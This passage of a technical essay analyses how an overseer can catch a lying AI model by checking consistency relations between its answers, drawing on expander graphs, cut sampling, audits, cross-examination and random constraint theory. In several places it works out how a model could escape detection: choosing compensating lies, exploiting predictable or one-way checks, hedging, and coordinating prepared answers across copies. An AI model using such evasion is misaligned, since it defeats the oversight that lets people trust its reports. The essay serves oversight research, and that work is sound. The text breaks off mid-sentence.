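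Expansion is even harder to check for small sets. *Reductions Between Expansion Problems* (2010) gives a formal version of the Small-Set Expansion Hypothesis, which says that it is NP-hard to tell two kinds of graph apart. In the first, some set containing a suitably small fraction of the nodes keeps almost all of its edges inside. In the second, every set of that size sends almost all of its edges outside. For a question graph, this would mean that no efficient method could always tell whether a small cover-up can hide nearly all of its contradictions or hardly any.

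The hypothesis implies the Unique Games Conjecture, a central statement about which problems are hard to approximate. An OpenAI model proved that conjecture in 2026, and Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, notes that the proof has a certificate in the proof checker Lean. The proof doesn't settle the hypothesis, because the implication runs only one way. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results from the same release, lists a hardness result for uniform sparsest cut, a problem closely related to finding h.

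These statements are about the worst case, and a particular graph may be easy to certify. Calculating λ is enough for Graph B. An overseer who only wants to know whether some cover-up leaves fewer contradictions than the lone lie can avoid the hard problem by computing a minimum cut for each question. But that cut may require lying on 5,000 questions, which is no use to a model that can give only 100 false answers. Finding the cover-up that leaves the fewest contradictions within such a limit is again a hard problem. The overseer may then have to rely on the eigenvalue bound, which can show that small cover-ups leave many contradictions but can't always show when they leave few.

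## How many relations must be checked?

Contradictions expose a lie only if the overseer checks the relations that contain them. Graph A (100 clusters joined in a ring) and Graph B (an expander) each have 100,000 relations, so checking either one completely means comparing 100,000 pairs of answers. An overseer who can make only some of these comparisons needs to know the chance of finding at least one broken relation. That chance depends heavily on whether the model can tell which relations the overseer will check.

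### Checks the model can't foresee

Suppose that the model has answered every question and can't change its answers. The overseer then checks each relation with probability p, the *checking rate*, deciding separately for each one. Suppose also that a check never goes wrong. A lie set with b contradictions escapes only if the overseer misses all b of them, so

*probability of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^b.*

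A lone lie breaks all d of the question's relations. If the overseer checks one relation in ten, the chance of detecting the lie is 41% when the question has 5 relations and 88% when it has 20. Reaching 95% takes 29 relations. As a rough guide, detection reaches 95% once p × b, the expected number of broken relations checked, is about 3.

A denser graph does not reduce the number of checks needed to catch a lone lie, because each check still tests only two answers. To catch the lie 95% of the time, the overseer needs a checking rate of about 3/d. A graph of n questions has nd/2 relations, so this rate requires about 1.5n checks whatever the value of d, or 15,000 checks for 10,000 questions. A very sparse graph needs even fewer. The ring of 10,000 questions, where each question has two relations, needs about 7,800. Extra relations are more useful when some of the checks go wrong.

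Drawing a new sample each time also raises the chance of catching a repeated lie. Suppose the model repeats the same lone lie in Graph B every week, and the overseer checks 1% of the relations each time. One sample has an 18% chance of catching the lie. Over ten weeks, that chance rises to 87% with new samples but stays at 18% if the overseer checks the same relations every week.

### Adding direct audits

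With 15,000 checks in Graph A, the checking rate is 0.15 and the overseer catches a lone lie 96% of the time. But a model that lies about a whole cluster leaves only two contradictions, so the same number of checks catches it 28% of the time. Raising that to 95% would take about 77,600 checks.

Direct audits, by contrast, catch a cluster of lies more easily than a lone lie. An overseer who audits 300 random answers out of the 10,000 will catch at least one of the 100 lies in the cluster about 95% of the time, but will catch a lone lie only 3% of the time. Catching the lone lie 95% of the time would take 9,500 audits.

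Let q be the share of answers that the overseer audits and s the number of false answers. A lie set escapes only if it gets past both the checks and the audits:

*probability of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^b × (1 − q)^s.*

| What the overseer does in Graph A | Lone lie (1 false answer, 20 contradictions) | Whole cluster (100 false answers, 2 contradictions) |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 relation checks | 96% | 28% |
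| 300 audits | 3% | 95% |
| Both | 96% | 97% |

Compensating lies can reduce the number of contradictions, but each one is another false answer that audits can detect. Using both methods therefore protects against both kinds of lie with a small fraction of the work that either method would require alone.

The model's best response is the lie set with the smallest value of xb + ys, where x = −ln(1 − p) and y = −ln(1 − q), because that set has the highest chance of escape. This has the same form as a penalty of x for each contradiction and y for each false answer. At these rates x is about 0.163 and y about 0.030, so the model should tell at most five extra lies to remove one contradiction. Falsifying the whole cluster takes 99 extra lies to remove 18 contradictions, or 5.5 for each, which makes it slightly riskier than the lone lie. The overseer can use a minimum cut to find the best response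 for any question, because the chance of an audit acts like a weak extra relation between each question and an anchor.

Graph B doesn't need the audits. If it has two truthfully answered anchors, every set of lies leaves at least 20 contradictions, so 15,000 secret checks catch any lie at least 96% of the time.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) discusses a limit of using audits alone. In the paper, an AI system has to convince a weaker verifier that the result of a long computation is right. The computation relies on many outside answers, such as human judgements, and the verifier can look up only a few of them. The paper calls the computation robust if its result stays the same when a small share ε of the answers are wrong. In that case the verifier needs to look up only about 1/ε answers, or a few times that for high confidence. The 300 audits above fit this pattern, with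 ε at 1%. If the result depends on every answer being right, the verifier would have to look up all of them. An overall judgement based on 10,000 answers might well be robust, but a judgement about whether one particular safety test is sound isn't. Relations are most useful for judgements of this second kind.

Chen and colleagues' protocol also makes the system commit to its answers before the spot checks. The system sends a checksum, a short value computed from all the answers, and later has to prove that its answers match it. Otherwise, the system could see which answers the verifier asks about and then choose between several sets of answers.

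### Checks the model can predict

A model that can predict which relations the overseer will check only has to keep its lies consistent with those relations. It might predict them because the overseer reuses one list of checks, or because it learned during training which kinds of relation the overseer tends to check. Only the graph of checked relations then matters for exposing a lie.

Suppose the overseer checks a random tenth of the relations in Graph B and the model knows which ones. About 12% of the questions (0.9²⁰), or about 1,200, have no checked relation, so the model can lie about any one of them with no risk of detection. When the checks were secret, a lone lie had an 88% chance of being detected whichever question the model chose.

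Other questions belong to small groups that no checked relation connects to the rest. If Graph B is a random graph, then by a standard calculation nearly a fifth of its questions, including the 1,200 with no checks, are outside the main connected piece. An anchor in the main piece doesn't protect any of them.

An overseer whose checks are predictable should therefore choose them deliberately. A spanning tree connects 10,000 questions with only 9,999 relations. If the overseer checks all of them and has one anchor, every lie produces a contradiction, even if the model has seen the list. This takes about as many checks as the random tenth, which left 1,200 questions unprotected. But a lie may break only one relation in the tree, so a single faulty check could hide it.

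### Sampling that preserves every boundary

To keep more of the original graph's redundancy, the overseer needs a sample that includes roughly the same share of every boundary. Karger (2000), in *Random Sampling in Cut, Flow, and Network Design Problems*, proved a condition under which uniform random sampling achieves this. Let c be the size of the smallest boundary of any set of questions, leaving out the empty set and the whole graph. *Spectral Sparsification*, a chapter of lecture notes, gives the theorem in a simple form. If the overseer checks each relation with probability

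*p = 9 ln n / (ε²c),*

then with probability at least 1 − 4/n, every boundary contains between 1 − ε and 1 + ε times the expected number of checked relations.

The theorem is surprising because the sample has to represent every boundary at once, and the number of boundaries grows exponentially with n. Karger's proof combines two facts. First, the chance that a boundary's sampled share strays far from the average falls exponentially with the boundary's size. Second, small boundaries are rare, since fewer than n^(2α) boundaries are at most α times the size of the smallest. Together, these facts keep the total chance of failure across all boundaries low.

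The factor of ln n appears when the model can predict which relations will be checked. If the sample is secret, the model must choose one lie set without knowing whether the sample will miss it. A model that knows the sample can search through every lie set for one that the sample misses. Some growth with n is unavoidable for a uniform sample. In Graph B, the overseer would have to check about 37% of the relations to bring the expected number of questions without a checked relation down to one.

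The theorem's constants are too large for it to help with a graph like Graph B. For 10,000 questions and ε = 1/2, the formula gives a checking rate below 1 only if c is more than about 332, and c is 20 in Graph B. A sample might still do well, because checking half of Graph B's relations would leave less than a 1% chance that any question had no checked relation. Karger also warns that the method covers only undirected graphs, which here means two-way relations.

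### Relations the overseer should always check

Uniform sampling uses the same checking rate everywhere, so one weakly connected region sets the rate for the whole graph. *Spectral Sparsification* gives the example of a dumbbell, two complete graphs joined by a single edge. That edge is a bridge, meaning that removing it disconnects the graph. If the overseer predictably skips this edge, the model can falsify every answer on one side without breaking any checked relation, unless that side has its own anchor. The overseer therefore has to check every bridge, however well connected the rest of the graph is.

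Benczúr and Karger's solution, first presented in 1996 and set out in *Randomized Approximation Schemes for Cuts and Flows in Capacitated Graphs* (2018), is to sample relations at different rates. A relation deep inside a dense cluster gets a low rate, because many others cross the same boundaries, and a relation that crosses a small boundary gets a high one. They proved that a sample of order n log n / ε² relations can then preserve every boundary, even when c is tiny. Each sampled relation is weighted by one over its sampling probability to keep the totals right.

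Spielman and Srivastava (2008), in *Graph Sparsification by Effective Resistances*, improved on the 1996 method by basing the rates on *effective resistance*, a quantity from physics. If every relation is a one-ohm resistor, a relation's effective resistance equals the voltage between its two ends when a current of one ampere is sent from one end to the other. The voltage is low when there are many other routes between the two questions, because the current spreads out. It reaches its maximum of 1 when the relation is a bridge, because all the current has to pass through it. Effective resistance is also the probability that a spanning tree chosen at random contains the relation, which is 1 for a bridge because every spanning tree has to contain every bridge.

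The links between the clusters in Graph A are almost bridges. Current can bypass a link only by going round the ring through the other 99, so each link has an effective resistance of at least 0.99. The effective resistances in any connected graph add up to n − 1, which leaves an average of about 0.1 for the relations inside the clusters. By this measure, the links are about ten times as important as a typical relation.

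With only 10,000 questions, this theorem doesn't guarantee a saving either. For ε = 1/2, the constants in *Spectral Sparsification* give a sample size of about 2.2 million relations, but Graph A has only 100,000. The ranking is still useful, though. If the overseer checks all 100 links and a secretly chosen 15% of the other relations, the overseer will always catch a lie about one whole cluster and will catch a lone lie at least 96% of the time. The 100 extra checks can replace the 300 audits, provided that the overseer knows the graph well enough to find the links.

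### When one answer is in doubt

Sometimes the overseer cares about one particular answer, such as whether a safety test is sound. It then makes more sense to start at that question and check each relation along a path to an anchor. By the path argument, at least one of these relations must fail if the answer is false, so the number of checks is the length of the path.

| Graph of 10,000 questions with one anchor | Average number of relations on the shortest path |
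|---|---|
| Ring | 2,500 |
| Square grid | 50 |
| Graph A (clusters) | roughly 70 |
| Graph B (expander) | between 3 and 4 |

The path is short in Graph B because the number of questions within reach grows quickly with each step. There are 20 questions one step away, up to 20 × 19 two steps away, and up to 20 × 19² three steps away. The search therefore reaches most of the graph after about log n / log(d − 1) steps, which is 3.1 for 10,000 questions of degree 20.

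*Cutoff phenomena for random walks on random regular graphs* (2008) gives this as the typical distance in large random graphs, and *Cutoff on all Ramanujan graphs* (2015) proves that it also holds in the best expanders, from any starting point to almost every other node. These results describe the limit as graphs grow. For a graph of this size, counting shows that at most 7,621 questions can be within three steps of the anchor, so some are at least four steps away.

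In an expander, auditing an answer by following a path therefore takes little work, although it works only if the relations are exact. In the ring, finding more anchors would usually take less work than following a long path. With 100 anchors spaced evenly round the ring, the average path falls from 2,500 relations to 25.

A second AI system could reduce the work further by pointing to the broken relation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) describe a protocol where one system writes out every step of a computation, a rival names a step it thinks is wrong, and the verifier checks only that step. They proved that the verifier needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the computation is. On the ring, the overseer could check one relation instead of 2,500. This works only if the rival can find the mistake and has a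 reason to report it.

### Cross-examination

The path argument assumes that the model's answer to each question stays fixed. But if the overseer asks the questions while following a path from a doubtful question *v* through a question *a* to an anchor *r*, the model may infer where the path leads and change its answer to *a* between the two checks, so that both relations seem to hold.

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues found the same problem in debates between people (*Writeup*, 2020). One honest and one dishonest debater argued about physics puzzles in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. In one puzzle, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it floated in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't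 make the water spill over. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater could defend each step by switching between these meanings, and the honest debater had trouble explaining the switch to the judge in the few words allowed.

Their solution was *cross-examination*. A debater can question a copy of the opponent from when the opponent made the claim. The copy has no access to the later debate, so it can't adjust its answer to protect whichever step has since come under attack. The honest debater asks the copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air, then attacks the step that the answer makes false. The honest debater can also question several copies and show the judge any inconsistency between their answers.

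An overseer can't question an earlier copy of a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues suggested teams of two in which one partner leaves the room and later answers questions knowing only what was said before they left. This is much easier with a language model because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, the overseer can run several copies of the model or remove earlier messages from its input. In a question graph, the overseer would ask about v and a in separate conversations. The copy answering about a would then have no information about whether the overseer will compare its answer with v or with r. It would also have no record of the lie about v, so it would have to work out independently which compensating lie to tell.

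Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser prove a theorem behind this intuition in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, where they compare the method to questioning two bank-robbery suspects in separate rooms. They show that a verifier who questions separate provers can establish exactly the same things as one who consults a source whose answers were all fixed in advance. In the proof, the verifier puts each question to several provers chosen at random from a large group, and rejects if any two disagree. An answer that differs from the majority's passes only if all the chosen provers give it. The chance of this is at most (2/3)^k for k provers, or about 4% for eight.

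With cross-examination, then, the answers are fixed again, so the path argument and the detection formulas hold. But fixed answers can still be false. Copies of the same model may all give the same prepared answers without communicating, and if those answers include enough compensating lies, questioning more copies won't expose them.

Barnes and colleagues found the technique promising in several practical examples, but worried that a debater might escape it by being evasive. They also expected strange incentives in training. A dishonest debater would want to give answers that its own copies can predict but its opponent can't, even though the opponent is another copy of the same model. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates must make the same move but can't secretly agree on one. They suspected that such a game has no equilibrium,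 so training might never settle on a stable strategy.

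## Which relations force other answers to change, and how many are needed?

The boundary of a lie set equals its number of contradictions only if every relation is two-way, but many of the relations an overseer can state are one-way. For example, editing a test log makes it differ from its backup, but a disk fault could also cause the difference. If someone did edit the log, lying only about the edit doesn't break this relation, while lying only about the difference does. The number of relations at a question therefore doesn't show how many a lie would break.

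### What each relation rules out

Two yes-or-no questions, A and B, have four possible pairs of answers. Equivalence and negation each rule out two of them, while a one-way relation rules out only one.

| Relation | Answers that break it | Lies that never break it | What other lies can force |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B match | One yes and one no | None | A lie about either forces a lie about the other |
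| A and B differ | Two yeses or two noes | None | A lie about either forces a lie about the other |
| If A then B | Yes to A, no to B | Denying A, asserting B | Asserting A forces yes to B; denying B forces no to A |
| Not both A and B | Two yeses | Denying either | Asserting one forces no to the other |
| At least one of A and B | Two noes | Asserting either | Denying one forces yes to the other |

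In the last three rows, the forced answer may happen to be true. If the model falsely asserts A but B is true anyway, it doesn't have to lie about B. An equivalence is two implications in opposite directions, and a negation combines "not both" with "at least one". An overseer can therefore turn a one-way relation into an equivalence or a negation by finding the other relation in the pair, provided that it also holds.

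To see how much weaker one-way relations are, suppose that every relation in Graph B (the expander in which each question has 20 relations) is an implication, and that the correct answer is yes for a random half of the questions. An implication between a false statement and a true one must run from the false one to the true one, and a lie about just one of them never breaks it. An implication between two true statements or two false ones can run in either direction, and a lie about a given statement breaks it in only one of those directions.

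A lone lie therefore breaks about five of its question's 20 relations instead of all 20. The 15,000 secret checks that caught a lone lie 96% of the time now catch it about 53% of the time. By the same calculation, about 32 of the 10,000 questions have no relation that a lone lie would break, and the model can choose to lie on one of those.

### Cuts with arrows

The cut argument still works for implications if we draw "A implies B" as an arrow from A to B. No arrow runs from a yes to a no in the true answers, and every arrow that does in the model's answers is a contradiction.

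Suppose the model falsely denies v, and a chain of arrows leads to v from an anchor whose true answer is yes. The answers along the chain start with a yes and end with a no, so at least one arrow must run from a yes to a no. If the model falsely asserts v, the chain has to run the other way, from v to an anchor whose true answer is no. Menger's theorem also holds for directed graphs, so for a graph of implications:

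*Fewest contradictions after falsely denying v = largest number of edge-disjoint directed paths to v from anchors whose answer is yes.*

*Fewest contradictions after falsely asserting v = largest number of edge-disjoint directed paths from v to anchors whose answer is no.*

Suppose someone did edit the test log, and the overseer can establish that the log differs from its backup, that the file changed after the test ended, and that someone opened it for writing. The implications run only from the edit to these facts, so the model can admit all three and deny the edit without violating any relation. If each fact were equivalent to the edit, denying the edit would contradict all three.

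A model can deny any question that has only outgoing implications without changing its other answers, however many implications there are. It can likewise assert anything that has only incoming ones. This is a problem for an overseer, because the evidence of a hidden act is often its consequences, each of which could have had another cause. For example, to expose a false denial that someone edited a log, the overseer needs an implication that leads to the edit, such as "if the log differs from its backup and the disk has no faults, someone edited it". To use that rule, the overseer also needs the model's answer about the disk.

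One-way relations, unlike two-way ones, can expose a model that reverses every answer. If a false statement implies a true one, the model will say yes to the first and no to the second, which violates the implication. But one-way relations also allow new ways to be consistently wrong. A model that always says no satisfies every implication and every "not both" relation, while one that always says yes satisfies every implication and every "at least one" relation.

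### Consistency without commitment

Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, found small language models that come close to both extremes. They gave each model premises and asked, in separate questions, whether a conclusion followed and whether its negation followed. Consistent premises can't imply both, so the two answers stand in a "not both" relation. They added the model's probabilities of "yes" on the two questions and counted any excess over 1 as a violation. A model that leans towards "no" on both questions therefore has no violation, whether or not it understands the premises.

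On 204 examples, Qwen2.5-3B had by far the smallest average violation of the four main models, 0.025, but it committed to a conclusion or its negation on only 7.4% of them. Neither followed in 62 of the examples, so committing to neither was sometimes correct, but the model did this more than 90% of the time whatever the right answer was. TinyLlama-1.1B committed on 79.4% of the examples and had a violation on every one, because it leaned towards yes on both questions. The two models had similar overall accuracy, at 38% and 34%. Both are tiny by current standards, and nothing suggests that they hedged on purpose. The result shows only that a model can have a low average violation because it rarely commits to an answer.

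Vague answers have the same effect. If the model says that the log "may have been touched during maintenance", the overseer can't tell whether to count that as a yes or a no, and many relations hold on at least one of those readings. Counting refusals would help with a model that won't answer, but it would miss plain denials, and a denial can satisfy an implication without committing the model to anything else.

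A better remedy is to add an "at least one" relation. The overseer could list the possible reasons the log differs from its backup and require the model to accept at least one. To deny the edit, the model would then have to assert another cause, such as a disk fault, whose consequences the overseer can check. This works only if the list is complete.

### Relations among three or more answers

Suppose the overseer asks whether a system passed test A, whether it passed test B, and whether the two tests had the same result. The number of yes answers must be odd, because it is three if the system passed both tests and one otherwise. This is a *parity* relation, a rule that fixes whether the number of yes answers is odd or even.

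Parity relations arise whenever an overseer doesn't know whether two answers should match and has to ask the model. *On the freezing of variables in random constraint satisfaction problems* (Semerjian, 2007) points out that changing several answers preserves a parity relation only if an even number of the answers involved change. Any single lie therefore breaks the relation, whatever the true answers are, but the model can repair it by falsifying any one of the other answers.

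Sums work similarly. If the number of tests run must equal the number passed plus the number failed, one false number breaks the sum, and the model must falsify a second to restore it. An inequality is looser. If the rule is only that the number passed can't exceed the number run, a model can raise the number passed from 180 to 195 out of 200 without breaking it.

A parity relation over an odd number of questions also rules out reversing every answer. For example, the three questions could be whether the system passed the first test, whether it passed the second, and whether the results differed. If it passed both, reversing all three answers would mean that it failed both and that the results differed, which is impossible. In a connected graph of two-way pairs, the only perfect lie is the complete reversal, so adding one three-question parity relation within the graph rules it out, as an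 anchor would. A parity relation over four questions wouldn't help, because reversing four answers leaves the parity unchanged.

### Why a small set of lies breaks many relations

Relations that involve more than two answers can be drawn as a graph with questions on the left, relations on the right, and a line from each relation to every question it involves. A relation is a *unique neighbour* of a lie set S if it involves exactly one question in S. Equivalences, negations, sums and parities all fail when exactly one of their answers is false, so in a graph with only these kinds of relation, every unique neighbour is a contradiction. For relations between two questions, the unique neighbours are the boundary edges.

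*Simple Constructions of Unique Neighbor Expanders from Error-correcting Codes* (Kopparty, Ron-Zewi and Saraf, 2023) defines a unique-neighbour expander as a graph in which every non-empty set containing at most some fixed share of the questions has at least one unique neighbour. A stronger version requires the number of unique neighbours to grow in proportion to the size of the set.

The stronger version follows from ordinary expansion if the relations overlap little enough. Suppose each question takes part in d relations and the model tells s lies. The lies have ds lines to relations, so they involve at most ds different relations. Suppose they always involve at least (1 − ε)ds. Let u be the number of relations that involve exactly one lie and m the number that involve more. Then

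*u + m ≥ (1 − ε)ds and u + 2m ≤ ds.*

Subtracting the first inequality from the second gives m ≤ εds, and therefore u ≥ (1 − 2ε)ds. With d = 20 and ε = 0.1, any ten lies involve at least 180 relations and break at least 160 of them. The lower bound on u is trivial once ε reaches one half.

Graphs that expand less can still work if each relation is stricter. Suppose s lies, each appearing in d relations, involve only ds/4 different relations, a quarter of the maximum. The ds connections between lies and relations then average four per relation, so at least one of these relations contains between one and four lies. If relations with one to four lies always fail, that relation must fail. Kopparty and colleagues trace this approach to a 1996 paper by Sipser and Spielman, who used it to build error-correcting codes. Such expansion is still used mainly in coding theory, including in locally testable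 codes, which detect errors by reading only a few symbols.

Someone designing a code can choose which symbols each check covers, whereas an overseer has to use whatever relations the subject supplies. The guarantee also covers only small sets of lies. If there are fewer parity relations than questions, linear algebra shows that some false set of answers satisfies every relation. The minimum size of such a set can change abruptly with the number of relations.

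### Random pairs

For two-way relations between random pairs of questions, the first threshold is an average degree of 1. Below it, as Achlioptas and Molloy (2011), in *The solution space geometry of random linear equations*, note, every connected piece almost certainly has at most on the order of log n questions, so the model can cover a lie by falsifying one small piece. Above it, one giant piece contains a fixed share z of all questions. A question belongs to this piece if at least one of its neighbours does. For average degree c, this gives

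*z = 1 − e^(−cz).*

The giant piece grows smoothly from nothing as c rises above 1. At c = 2 it contains about 80% of the questions, and a model can completely hide a lie about one of these only by reversing its answers to all of them.

Connecting every question takes many more relations. If n questions have an average of c random relations each, the expected number with no relation is about ne^(−c), which falls to one when c equals ln n. Erdős and Rényi showed that the whole graph becomes connected around the same point. For 10,000 questions, this is an average of 9.2 relations per question, or about 46,000 random relations in total, compared with 9,999 in a spanning tree.

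### Random parities over three questions

Parity relations over three random questions have two thresholds in the ratio of relations to questions, near 0.818 and 0.918. Each relation involves three questions, so the average question appears in about 2.46 relations at the first threshold and 2.75 at the second.

When the model lies about v, each relation that contains v needs one more false answer. If one of these relations also contains a question that appears in no other relation, the model can lie about that question without breaking anything else. Otherwise, the next lie breaks other relations, which then need more false answers. We can find where cover-ups can't stop early by removing every relation that contains a question found in no other relation, and repeating until no such relation remains. Any relations left form the *core*, in which every question appears in at least two relations.

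Achlioptas and Molloy, and independently Ibrahimi, Kanoria and colleagues in *The set of solutions of random XORSAT formulae* (2011), proved results for both sides of the first threshold that hold with a probability approaching 1 as the number of questions, n, grows. Below this threshold, 0.818, there is no core, and Ibrahimi and colleagues note that a model could then change any answer by altering at most on the order of log n others. The number of answers it must alter rises near the threshold, following a power law according to *On the dynamics of the glass transition on Bethe lattices*. With Semerjian's exponent of about 1.59, halving the distance to the threshold roughly triples that number.

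Above 0.818, a large core appears all at once. An answer is *frozen* if the model can't change it through a series of small changes that each keep every relation intact. Leaving aside rare exceptions, an answer is frozen if at least one of its relations has two other answers that are frozen. If z is the share of frozen answers and α is the number of relations per question, this gives

*z = 1 − e^(−3αz²).*

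The term is z² because both of the other answers must be frozen, and it turns the smooth growth seen with pairs into a jump. Below the threshold of 0.818, the only solution is z = 0. At the threshold, a second solution appears at z = 0.715.

| Relations per question | Share of questions in the core | Share of answers frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Just below 0.818 | 0% | 0% |
| Just above 0.818 | 36% | 72% |
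| 0.918 | 63% | 88% |

The second column follows from formulas in *Alternative solutions to diluted p-spin models and XORSAT problems*, by Mézard, Ricci-Tersenghi and Zecchina. The frozen share is larger than the core because the core's answers determine many answers outside it.

Achlioptas and Molloy proved that changing a core answer forces a constant fraction of all the answers to change at the same time, with one exception. A few core questions may form a short ring in which each question is in exactly two core relations and each of these relations contains exactly two of the ring's questions. Falsifying the whole ring changes two answers in each of these relations, so every core relation still holds. On average, the total number of questions in such rings stays bounded however large the graph is. Mézard and colleagues had missed this exception, and it could matter here because a model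 that chooses its own lies could look for a ring. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the constant fraction, so a model that can give false answers to 1% of the questions might still be able to make all the forced changes.

Between the two thresholds, the core still has many consistent sets of answers. Mézard and colleagues show that a core with N questions and M relations has about 2^(N − M) of them. In a graph of 10,000 questions, the core just above 0.818 has about 3,577 questions and 2,996 relations, which leaves roughly 2⁵⁸¹ consistent sets. Near 0.918, the core has about 6,330 of each, so the exponent falls to zero.

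The usual mathematical model sets each parity to odd or even at random, and above 0.918 relations per question, no set of answers satisfies every relation. In a question graph, the parities come from the true answers, which therefore always satisfy every relation. The second threshold then marks the point at which the core no longer has exponentially many false alternatives to the truth. *A review of the Statistical Mechanics approach to Random Optimization Problems* (2008) explains that some answers outside the core can still change. At 0.918, about 12% of answers are still not frozen, including the roughly 6% that belong to no relation. Giving every question at least one relation would take about 31,000 random relations, more than three times the number at this threshold.

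A model that knows the relations can find a consistent false story by Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving linear equations. Finding the story with the fewest lies is much harder. Achlioptas and Molloy note that finding the consistent set of answers closest to a given set is NP-complete. A dense graph of parities might therefore lead a model with limited computing power to tell many more lies than necessary.

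### Looser rules freeze later

Parity relations are unusually strict. A three-question parity relation fails for four of the eight possible combinations of answers, while a rule such as "if A and B, then C" fails for only one. Mathematicians study rules of this second kind as random k-SAT, in which each relation rules out exactly one combination of its k answers. A lone lie breaks such a relation only if it produces that combination, so the number of other answers that must change to hide a lie depends on the true answers as well as on the graph.

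Semerjian calculated how many relations per question are needed before a nonzero share of answers can't change without forcing an unlimited number of others to change.

| Answers in each relation | Parities | Rules that exclude one combination |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.818 | 4.40 |
| 4 | 0.772 | 10.55 |
| 5 | 0.702 | 21.22 |
| 6 | 0.637 | 39.87 |

Adding conditions to a rule makes it much less useful for exposing lies. The figures in the last column are for random trees and only approximate those for random graphs. For four answers, *Clusters of solutions and replica symmetry breaking in random k-satisfiability* (2008) estimates the figure for random graphs at about 9.88, using methods from physics that do not prove it.

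According to the same work, consistent sets of answers in k-SAT can separate into distant clusters before any answers freeze. With parities, both happen at the same density. So even if an overseer knows that very different consistent sets of answers exist, they can't infer that a lie about one particular question would require changing many other answers. The model may still be able to change that answer and a few others within a single cluster.

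Proofs exist for some of these models. Molloy and Restrepo (2012), in *Frozen variables in random boolean constraint satisfaction problems*, found the exact freezing threshold for a family of relations that includes "these answers are not all the same", provided that each relation has at least 30 answers. Above the threshold, almost every consistent set of answers has a fixed share of frozen answers, and below it, almost none are frozen. For k-SAT itself, they cite an earlier proof by Achlioptas and Ricci-Tersenghi that, at suitable densities and with at least eight answers per relation, most answers in every consistent set cannot be changed one at a time. This result is weaker because it may still be possible to change two or three answers together.

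### What random graphs leave out

Relations in a real subject are probably clustered by topic and mostly one-way, unlike those in the random graphs behind these thresholds. Suppose each of Graph A's 100 clusters had its own dense core of parity relations, with few relations between clusters. A lie might then force 72 of the 100 answers in its cluster to change, which is less than 1% of the answers in the graph. The cluster would look frozen to someone who checked only that cluster, but the model could still falsify it by changing this small share of its answers.

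Real relations also often follow from one another. If A matches B and B matches C, then A must match C. The third relation gives the overseer another check but doesn't reduce the number of consistent stories. A graph could therefore have well over 0.918 relations per question and still leave its answers largely unconstrained.

One-way relations are a more serious problem, because a model can falsely deny a claim without changing its answers about anything the claim implies, however many implications there are. An overseer who had measured the density of an actual question graph would therefore still need to know which way its relations run. For a graph of implications, the overseer can compute the directed minimum cut for each important question twice, once for a false denial and once for a false assertion. If the result is zero, the model can tell that lie without contradicting itself, and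 the overseer needs a new rule, an anchor or a direct audit.

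## What if other answers or the checks are wrong too?

So far we have assumed that checks are never wrong, so a single contradiction proves that some answer is false. In practice, a check can go wrong because the relation has exceptions, the overseer misreads a vague answer, or an honest model gives two answers that don't fit together. Suppose each check gives the wrong result with probability ε, independently of the others. If an honest model contradicts itself on one related pair in ten, for example, ε is at least 0.1.

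At that rate, entirely truthful answers in Graph B (the expander with 10,000 questions and 20 relations each) produce about 10,000 apparent contradictions. A lone lie adds about 16, which is too few to notice because the total varies by about 95 either way by chance. The lie is much easier to see when each answer's relations are examined separately, because on average 18 of its 20 relations appear broken, compared with two of 20 for a true answer.

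### Counting contradictions around one question

Suppose the overseer judges an answer false if at least half of its d relations appear broken, and suppose for now that all the neighbouring answers are true. The overseer can then misjudge the answer only if at least half of the d checks go wrong. The probability that a particular set of k checks goes wrong and the rest go right is ε^k(1 − ε)^(d − k). If k is at least d/2 and ε is below one half, this is at most (ε(1 − ε))^(d/2). There are 2^d possible sets of wrong checks, so

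*probability of misjudging one question ≤ (2√(ε(1 − ε)))^d.*

At ε = 0.1, the expression in brackets is 0.6, so each extra relation reduces the bound by 40%. To keep the expected number of misjudgements among 10,000 questions below 0.05, the bound must be at most 0.000005, which takes about 24 relations per question. At ε = 0.3, the expression is 0.917, and meeting the same standard takes about 140 relations per question. The requirement grows slowly with the number of questions: at ε = 0.1, ten million questions would need 38 relations each.

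The bound is somewhat pessimistic. An exact calculation for Graph B gives about 0.07 expected misjudgements at ε = 0.1, but about 480 at ε = 0.3. Even at ε = 0.3, the checks can produce a useful shortlist. If the overseer directly audits every answer for which more than half of the relations appear broken, it audits about 171 true answers and catches a lone lie 95% of the time. Random auditing would need 9,500 audits to catch the lie as often.

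One-way relations make a lie harder to distinguish from a true answer. If every relation in Graph B is an implication, a lone lie breaks only about five of the 20 relations it is part of. At ε = 0.1, it shows about six apparent contradictions instead of 18, while a true answer still shows about two. An overseer who investigated every answer with four or more apparent contradictions would look into about 1,330 true answers.

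### Recovering every answer

If the neighbouring answers may also be false, the overseer has to judge all of them together. *Decoding binary node labels from censored edge measurements* (Abbe, Bandeira and colleagues, 2014) studies an equivalent problem. Each node of a graph has one of two hidden labels, and each edge carries a measurement, wrong with probability ε, of whether the labels at its two ends match. For a graph of two-way relations, the labels are "true" and "false", and the measurement is whether the relation appears to hold. The best guess is the labelling that disagrees with the fewest measurements. As before, an anchor has to settle which group is true.

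Suppose a labelling is wrong about a set of questions S with b boundary edges. It can fit the checks as well as the correct labelling only if at least half of the b checks on those edges went wrong, which happens with probability at most (2√(ε(1 − ε)))^b. Larger boundaries therefore still protect against larger sets of lies, as they did when checks were perfect.

Without noise, a spanning tree was enough, and its average degree is below 2. Abbe and colleagues proved that with any fixed amount of noise, the average degree must grow at least in proportion to log n, whatever the shape of the graph. In a large sparse graph, many questions have no relations with each other, so each has an independent chance of having at least half its checks go wrong. If the degree stays fixed while the number of questions grows, this will almost certainly happen to one of them, and the overseer will misjudge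 that question at least half the time.

Hajek, Wu and Xu (2015), in *Achieving Exact Cluster Recovery Threshold via Semidefinite Programming*, found the exact threshold for random graphs. As n grows, recovering every label becomes possible when the average degree exceeds

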